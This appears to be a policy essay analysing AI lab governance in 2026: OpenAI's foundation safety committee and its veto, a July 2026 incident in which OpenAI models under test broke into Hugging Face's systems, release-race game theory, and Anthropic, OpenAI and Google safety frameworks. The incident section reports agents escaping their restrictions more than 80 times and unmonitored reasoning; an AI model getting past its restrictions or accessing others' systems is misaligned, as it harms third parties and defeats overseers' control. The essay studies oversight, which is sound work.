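The group thought the outcome was much better than the proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, was more favorable. It praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete".

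Losing the right to govern AGI narrowed the foundation's power over release decisions. The old rules excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could have decided, for any reason connected with the mission, never to sell it. To make the same decision today, the foundation would need a safety or security reason, or the agreement of the company's board.

The foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class N, and can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these shareholders could use that power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. For now that would be very hard. If each ordinary share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against removal, the others would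 need about 90% of the remaining shares. Even if they succeeded, the foundation would choose the replacement.

The foundation's financial interest in OpenAI may be a bigger worry. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value now costs the foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this rewards speed and could bias the committee.

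OpenAI's share price must grow about 17% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years. A 90-day delay is less than 2% of that period, so the warrant gives the foundation little reason to refuse a single delay. It gives a stronger reason to refuse a series of delays that might leave OpenAI permanently behind its rivals. The directors don't receive this money themselves, but people who run a charity usually want it to have more to give away.

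### How the committee could stop a launch

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

An approval right suggests that OpenAI needs the committee's consent before launching a model, while a power to halt suggests that it can launch unless the committee objects. A slow or divided committee would therefore delay a release only if OpenAI needed its approval. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the committee, has spoken in court of a "final review", which suggests that models reach the committee before launch.

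In the 90-day case, the committee could give the testers their time without having to show that the model had crossed a danger threshold. It couldn't lawfully weigh the lost sales. Nor would it need to replace a director or win four votes on a board, as Anthropic's trustees might.

Kolter can also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive whatever information its directors receive about safety and security. This helps only with matters that reach the directors, so he might never hear of the testers' request if management didn't pass it on to the board.

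If management launched anyway, the foundation and California's attorney general would have ways to respond, but all of them take time. The foundation could try to enforce the contract in court or remove the company's directors. Removing them would be awkward, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would have to dismiss themselves or one another. The attorney general could take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

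### What counts as a safety issue

The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not explained publicly what that phrase includes. The contract between the foundation and the company might settle this, as might a September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority. Neither is public, although OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general.

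A request to test a model for deception for another 90 days is surely a safety matter. It is less clear whether the committee could block a price cut that brought in millions of new users, or the closure of a team that studies catastrophic risks. In a September report, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A company that defined safety narrowly could treat all of these as ordinary business, and its directors could then also consider shareholders' financial interests.

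The mission-only rule covers whatever the committee's members decide in that role, but it doesn't establish whether management has to obey them on a disputed subject. The agreement is clearer about staff and other support. If the foundation's board and the company disagree about how much is needed, the board decides. A similar provision for disagreements about the meaning of "safety and security" would have made the veto much stronger.

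Leaving the phrase open helps because nobody in 2025 could list every danger a model might pose in 2030, and management could easily have argued that a new problem wasn't on a fixed list. An open phrase could let the committee claim more authority over time, but only if its members are willing to argue with the company.

### The two delays

When the attorneys general announced the agreement, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

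On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's suit that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that many other times it had also delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is the best evidence that the veto works, and it came from a witness under oath. It also counts against the claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that the leading labs all end up resolving any tension in favor of financial interest. But in the answers Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A one-week delay to a minor model would cost OpenAI almost nothing. Management might even have welcomed a formal request for a delay if engineers were already behind schedule.

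The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's reports, worries about the second. In 80,000 Hours' interview summary *OpenAI*, he doubts that part-time directors under pressure from investors would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a multibillion-dollar product.

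The less formal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee that regularly holds up a model by asking for more data gives staff a reason to prepare that data in advance. Managers would then do more testing without receiving a refusal, and outsiders would not see the committee's effect. OpenAI could support this favorable interpretation by publishing how long each delay lasted and why, perhaps months later to protect trade secrets.

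### The people on the committee

Before September 2026, the committee's four members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Kolter was the only member who sat on just the foundation's board.

On September 9 the foundation added Paul Christiano. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded an alignment research nonprofit, and advises the US government's center for testing AI models. In his government role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

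Christiano's appointment seems a real improvement. He can judge the test results himself, and he has spent much of his career taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously. His record also makes him hard to ignore, because if he resigned over a launch, people in the field would want to know why.

It also settled a legal question. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would sit only on the foundation's board, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. California's agreement refers to "one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). Read very literally, this might mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to give up a seat on the company's board. The version in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) simply requires two directors who aren't on the company's board, which OpenAI has.

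Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment by critics in October 2026, counts the promise as met. It calls this the bare minimum, because only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now free of the company's board. The other nine owe a duty to the mission as foundation directors, but as company directors they must balance it with investors' interests on most subjects. OpenAI added a person without reducing the number who serve on both boards. If the committee's earlier members have all stayed, those who also sit on the company's board still outnumber Kolter and Christiano by three to two.

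Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. The training could help a director who is confused about the law, but it would do less for one who understands the law and also admires the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

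Some directors have more specific interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a large enough customer to have a profile on OpenAI's website. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman personally own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Postponing one model would hardly affect such a contract, though a long halt to training might. But D'Angelo has opposed Altman at least once, as one of the directors who dismissed him as chief executive in 2023.

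The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. When CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would preserve the foundation's independence, the company did not respond, according to KPBS (2025).

### Staff of its own

A committee member with another job might have only a weekend to read hundreds of pages about a new model. Someone has to find the important pages, notice if a test is missing and call the engineer who ran the testing. If that person works for management, the committee sees mostly what management considers important.

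In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Since March 2026 the foundation had hired several people to give away money, but it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Taylor's answer has some merit, because safety researchers need to work beside the people who build the models, and a second laboratory inside the foundation would waste scarce experts. But the committee doesn't need a laboratory; five or six people who could read the results, rerun a few tests and talk to worried engineers in confidence would help it a great deal. Six people at an assumed $2 million each would cost $12 million a year, about 0.006% of the value of the foundation's stake.

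The agreement requires the company to supply the foundation with reasonable staff and services free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what the foundation needs if the two disagree. So if the committee has no staff, the board probably hasn't insisted on any. People on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers and shares, which is why Whitmer wants the committee to hire its own staff.

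The four outside groups that OpenAI let into the company in November could also inform the committee. They would help most if they could report to it directly, without first agreeing on the wording with the managers whose work they assess.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the committee could already have required it to stop the tests, because the committee's authority covers model development as well as deployment.

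Not For Private Gain lists several moments when someone might have stopped the tests. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the models' activity crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

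OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the veto failed because the committee lacked information, and better reporting would fix that. If the committee knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger, and better reporting might not help.

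No committee could have prevented all of the failure, because managers can't report what they haven't understood. But OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models inside the company, and later acknowledged that it had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. A staff member working for the committee could have asked in the spring which tests had no monitoring, without foreseeing how the attack would happen.

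Time was also short. Only three days passed between the crash and the restart, and part-time directors can't review every such decision over a holiday weekend. They could set a rule in advance, for example that any test in which a model gets past its restrictions must stop until the committee approves a restart. The veto would then apply by default, without anyone having to recognize an emergency and call a meeting.

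Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organizations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. That rating goes somewhat further than the evidence, because careful people who ignore profit can still misjudge a risk, and nothing yet public shows what the directors considered.

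California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a harsher conclusion and sued both the foundation and the company on November 16, after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

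OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet decided between the two accounts. To assess the veto, it would be most useful to know how many of the 80 incidents the committee knew about, and when it learned of them.

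The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to matter to either. A different method of counting might produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it works. Such an order could impose rules that the committee could have imposed itself.

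The suit also shows that the 2025 agreement guarantees the state little in practice. OpenAI had promised to meet with the attorney general's office at least every quarter and to provide "timely information about its operations". Within a year, the state was issuing subpoenas and complaining that OpenAI answered them with blog posts and redacted messages.

### The annual report and a stock market listing

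OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the anniversary of the restructuring. The agreement sets no exact date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. OpenAI could use the report to answer most of the open questions about the committee, including the reasons for the two delays.

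OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027. The foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds its Class N stock. Only the foundation's board can give up that stock, and selling ordinary shares to the public doesn't require it to do so. The company can't weaken the Class N rights without the foundation's written approval, and the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any material reduction in them. The notice doesn't let the state veto the change, but it gives the state time to sue.

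So the powers should survive a listing unless the foundation's directors agree to surrender them. Nine of those 11 directors are also directors of the company that would be raising the money. The committee's approval right is less secure because it rests on a separate contract that outsiders can't read. OpenAI must send California any material change to that contract, but it has to give advance notice only of material changes to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that both sets of rights will continue.

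New shares would also dilute the foundation's stake. If the stake fell from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their votes, instead of 90%, to remove a director. That would still be hard to reach, especially among thousands of small investors who rarely vote.

A public listing would change how investors could retaliate if the committee halted a release. In 2023 OpenAI depended on a few large investors who could refuse to fund it. Public shareholders who disliked a halt could sell their shares, but the company would keep the money it had already raised. A lower share price would hurt it mainly when it next needed to sell shares, which may be soon, given how much it spends. Employees' shares would also lose value on the day of the announcement, and employees could still threaten to leave.

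## Competition between labs and the release rules they set themselves

A board, trust or committee that can delay a model's release may choose not to because a rival is about to release something similar. Every lab can reason this way about the others, so two careful labs can both release models they wanted to keep testing.

### Why a lab that wants to wait may release

Suppose two evenly matched labs each have a new model, and the testers at both labs want more time. The numbers below are assumptions that stand for everything a lab cares about, including money, its position in the industry and its mission. Higher numbers are better.

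| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 10 each | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| Lab A releases | A gets 12, B gets 4 | 6 each |

Lab A gets 2 more by releasing, whatever Lab B does (12 instead of 10 if B waits, and 6 instead of 4 if B releases). Lab B is in the same position, so both release and get 6 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each lab would still gain 2 by breaking its promise.

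A penalty for releasing a model before finishing the tests solves the problem. If the penalty is 3, a lab that releases alone gets 9, and if both release, each gets 3. Waiting is now better by 1 whatever the other lab does, so both labs wait, each gets 10, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would work.

The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of customers who insist on finished tests. It could also come from inside the lab, because a company that minds exposing the public to an untested model already loses something by releasing it. Creating that kind of loss is roughly what a charter is for. But the lab may mind less once the rival has released, since the public is then already in danger. Suppose it loses 3 by releasing alone and only 1 by releasing alongside the rival. If the rival waits, the lab then gets 10 for waiting and 9 for releasing, but if the rival releases,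 it gets 4 for waiting and 5 for releasing. The lab does best by matching the rival, and with these numbers it should wait only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to wait. Two labs that both care about the public could therefore still release early because neither trusts the other to wait.

### What the table leaves out

Real labs are unequal, partly because customers who have built their software around one company's tools may stay with it through a delay. If Lab A would get 7 instead of 4 by waiting while Lab B releases, A does better to wait when B releases, and B goes first and collects 12. A penalty of 3 also would not deter a lab that gains 5 by going first.

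Labs also face this choice every few months, which can give them a reason to wait. Suppose each lab waits as long as the other does, and releases early forever after if the other breaks the pattern. A lab that breaks it gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round, getting 6 instead of 10. If each round matters a fraction *d* as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 4*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 whenever *d* is above one third. For any company that expects to be in business next year, *d* should be well above one third. The threat would not deter a lab that believed the next model could settle the race, because no later round would then matter. It also works only if the rival can see the breach, and outsiders rarely learn when a lab starts using an untested model internally.

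Some labs are outside any agreement. If the penalty binds only Lab A, A waits, because it gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing, while B releases and gets 12. Without the penalty, A would have got 6. A sensible lab could therefore, without hypocrisy, refuse a rule that binds it alone and ask for the same rule to bind everyone.

The table assumes that both labs are better off when both wait. It has no row for the public, so it does not show whether the labs' customers or anyone else would be better off too.

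### Anthropic's promise and its conditions

A safety framework can act as a self-imposed penalty if the lab loses something by breaking it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy came close to this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

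In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none like them. That fairly answers the charge of a sudden reversal, but it also means that the old pledge constrained the company less than many people had assumed.

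Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 8. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then send the decision, the report and staff criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

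Anthropic's board and trust normally only have to be told about a decision to go ahead, but both must approve the risk report if the decision depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and uses this argument even in part, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

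This is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto over a release, and it covers the argument that a lab in the two-lab game would be most tempted to make. But the rule has gaps. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose power the rule limits, decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the argument played a "major role". The requirement for board and trust approval applies to a periodic report, but not to the separate analysis that Anthropic must publish when it launches a much more capable model between reports. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the trust, without its consent.

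In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026). Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They get about 30 days to comment, starting within a week after the board and the trust receive the report, so the vote could come before the review.

Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

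- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

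Suppose Anthropic's testers want 90 days and a careless rival will launch in 30. Anthropic has no lead, and not every rival is careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers. These promises resemble the strategy of a lab that waits when it is confident the others will. They might work well between two labs, but among six, one careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the rest.

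### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The foundation's safety committee can halt the launch. The framework doesn't mention this power because OpenAI last updated the document in April 2025, before the restructuring.

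When OpenAI announced that update, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, and the announcement would at least let outsiders argue about whether OpenAI had met the others, although OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

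OpenAI's Charter also has the opposite kind of clause, which makes a careful rival's progress towards AGI a reason for OpenAI to stop competing. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to say in its first annual report whether it still holds to that promise and how it has prepared to keep it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the document doesn't name the person who approves a launch. The foundation's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary must see material changes to the framework itself.

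The newer framework makes no allowance for a rival's release. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release of a dangerous model would not make OpenAI's own model look safer.

Not For Private Gain calls the framework OpenAI published under California law a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, mostly covers models released outside the company, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Both can be right, because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to put fewer promises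 in that document and leave the more ambitious ones elsewhere.

OpenAI's models have advanced faster than its Preparedness Framework. The company had intended to add safeguards for the critical level before any model reached it, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising protections it should have specified in advance. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that capacity to serve customers or train models.

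It is also unclear who now does the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Google's allowance for misuse

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs Google DeepMind's models. Once a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify that body, but it may well be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Neither Alphabet's board nor anyone outside the company has to approve. If a model at a critical threshold poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to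 inform the relevant government authorities.

When Google judges the risk of misuse, it openly considers what its competitors' public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

That allowance doesn't appear in the corresponding rules for misalignment, which address the risk that the model itself will undermine human control. This seems right, because a rival's launch can mean that delaying a release does less to stop criminals, but it doesn't make the lab's own model less likely to deceive. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk doesn't make this distinction, although it calls for much more scrutiny when managers use the argument.

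A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

| Framework | Who decides | Who must be told | Who else must approve | If a rival has released a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, trust and staff; the public sees a redacted report | Board and trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Anthropic may count it, with extra explanation |
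| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or his designate | The foundation's safety committee, under the 2025 agreement | The same committee can halt a launch | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not named | The committee and the Irish board, about changes to the framework | Nobody named | No allowance |
| Google's framework | An unnamed internal body, probably the Launch Review forum | Governments, as an aim, in serious cases | Nobody outside that body | Counts when judging misuse |

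### Should a rival's risk count?

Anthropic's main defence is that society bears the total risk from all labs. It argues that if one lab pauses and the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company said in July that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A less obvious defence is that fixed limits tempt a lab to decide that its model is just below them. On February 10, two weeks before it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Even without cheating, the old rule could be undermined, because people tend to find reasons for the other answer when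 a finding would stop the company's work and the evidence is ambiguous. Under the current policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous and still release it, which is less reassuring but gives it less reason to skew the test results.

The argument against these clauses is that every lab can use them at once. Suppose each lab may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from existing models. Ten releases in a row could all obey that rule and together multiply the risk by 2.6. The labs would also be guessing at the existing risk, since each knows much more about the dangers of its own model than about a competitor's.

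A lab that announces it may release a model because others do could also make its rivals less worried about going first, since they know it may follow. But a promise to match rivals' caution gives them a reason to be careful, as in the repeated game. Anthropic's policy contains both the announcement and the promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that what a company does alone can differ from what it wants every company to do. But he would expect Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it recommends for the industry, and he doesn't think the new policy will lead it to do so.

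On balance, the clauses seem defensible for misuse, because a delay prevents less of it when a comparable model is already public, but they are hard to defend for faults in the lab's own model. If a lab does make the argument, it is much better to make it in writing, to people who have the power to refuse.

### How the frameworks scored in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) tries to measure how much these frameworks commit a company to. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

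Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

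The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between the median and the best practice is more informative, because some company had already made each of the better commitments, so the others can't easily claim they are impossible. The gap is widest for governance, which includes who can object to a release. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

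Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, nobody can tell from a framework in advance whether the testers will get their 90 days. Stelling and colleagues also warned that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

Scoring in the evaluation involved judgement, and the researchers checked whether companies had made commitments without testing how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that still included the pause pledge, and the company has published five new versions since, all in 2026. Some of the changes, such as the trust's role in outside reviews, would probably raise its governance score, while dropping the pledge would presumably lower its score elsewhere.

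Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine under California's law as $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost the lab an assumed $1.7 billion. The fine would have to be more than a thousand times larger to outweigh the gain from an early release, unless the embarrassment of being fined provided most of the deterrence.

### Attempts at joint restraint

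If labs release early because of rivalry, they could try to slow down together. Their employees asked for something like this first. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, signed by more than 1,100 people at AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was modest, since it concerned the means of slowing down and set no date for doing so. In terms of the two-lab game, the signatories wanted each lab to be able to see what the other was doing.

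In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later reported. They lead four of the six labs in the table of who controls what. That support is a good sign, but it is easy to give, because a lab that privately plans to release early loses nothing by saying that everyone should wait. In the two-lab table, such a lab would even gain if the other lab believed it.

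OpenAI seemed to accept in October that statements were not enough. It proposed combining collective action among labs with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier, which amounts to asking for government penalties.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. Their reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence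 (AI far more capable than people) than give up that control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implied that Altman was in a position to do something about it. This is a little unfair, because a lab that stops alone may just lose its customers to the others. But OpenAI could announce the limit it would accept and keep to it for a while, and rivals would learn more from that than from an essay. Anthropic had said hours earlier that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so some restraint is evidently possible without an agreement.

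Any agreement needs a measure that all sides trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. It is a single number that a lab could report without revealing how it built the model.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

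Kaplan's objection matters a lot for whether a deal would last. If labs could stay within the limit while their models became more dangerous, each would suspect the others of doing so, and suspicion is enough to make a lab release early. Using several measures would make the limit harder to game but give labs more to argue about. Still, publishing the figures was useful, because two rivals have started to discuss a number that both can compute.

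### The antitrust dispute

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind xAI's models. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

The two-lab table helps explain why agreements between labs to delay release are legally suspect. Both labs gain when both hold back, just as two companies gain when they agree to keep prices high. If the extra tests are worthless, a joint delay only makes customers wait longer for a better product and spares the labs the expense of competing. A safety agreement differs from a cartel in how it affects the public, and the labs' payoffs don't measure that effect.

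The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Companies that independently reach the same decision don't break this law, and a chief executive who endorses a rival's essay hasn't obviously promised to do anything. A private understanding about launch dates would be much legally riskier for the labs, and good intentions might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding among themselves because competition would endanger public safety.

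The labs disagree about how much antitrust law should limit their cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Altman is surely right about much of that work, since labs can share test methods or warn one another about an attack without agreeing on when to sell anything. Amodei's request makes more sense for the 90-day case, because two labs that promised each other to hold back comparable models until both had finished testing would be agreeing on launch dates.

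In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter deals that have little to do with safety, and the companies asking for it would benefit. Guidance carries less of that risk, and labs would learn from it which conversations regulators consider harmless. But it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September suit.

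The labs could avoid much of the problem if a government required the tests. Each lab would then be obeying the law instead of an arrangement with its competitors, and the law could also cover labs that would never have joined such an arrangement.

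## Public interest, national interest and government power over releases

A government that can make every lab finish its tests can also decide which customers get a model first, or keep the model for itself. Whether that serves the public depends on whether "the public" means humanity as a whole, the citizens of one country, the people who use a model, or the officials who currently hold power.

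"National interest" usually means what is good for a country's citizens, as judged by its government. Part of it is advantage over other countries. A cure for a disease is worth just as much to Americans if the French have it too, but a tool for breaking into computers is worth more to a government whose rivals don't have one. A company that promises to benefit all of humanity can seek such an advantage for its own country only if it thinks the rest of the world will end up better off. Dario Amodei seems to think so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

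### One model and four publics

Suppose a lab's new model finds a security flaw in software that hospitals use in 100 countries, and can find many more like it.

| Who gets the model first | Humanity | The nation's citizens | The model's users | The government of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Attackers and defenders everywhere start together | The same, at home | All get it now | Gains no lead over other states |
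| The nation's defenders | Hospitals abroad wait, and may be in more danger than before | Hospitals at home repair their systems first | Most wait | Gets safer systems at home |
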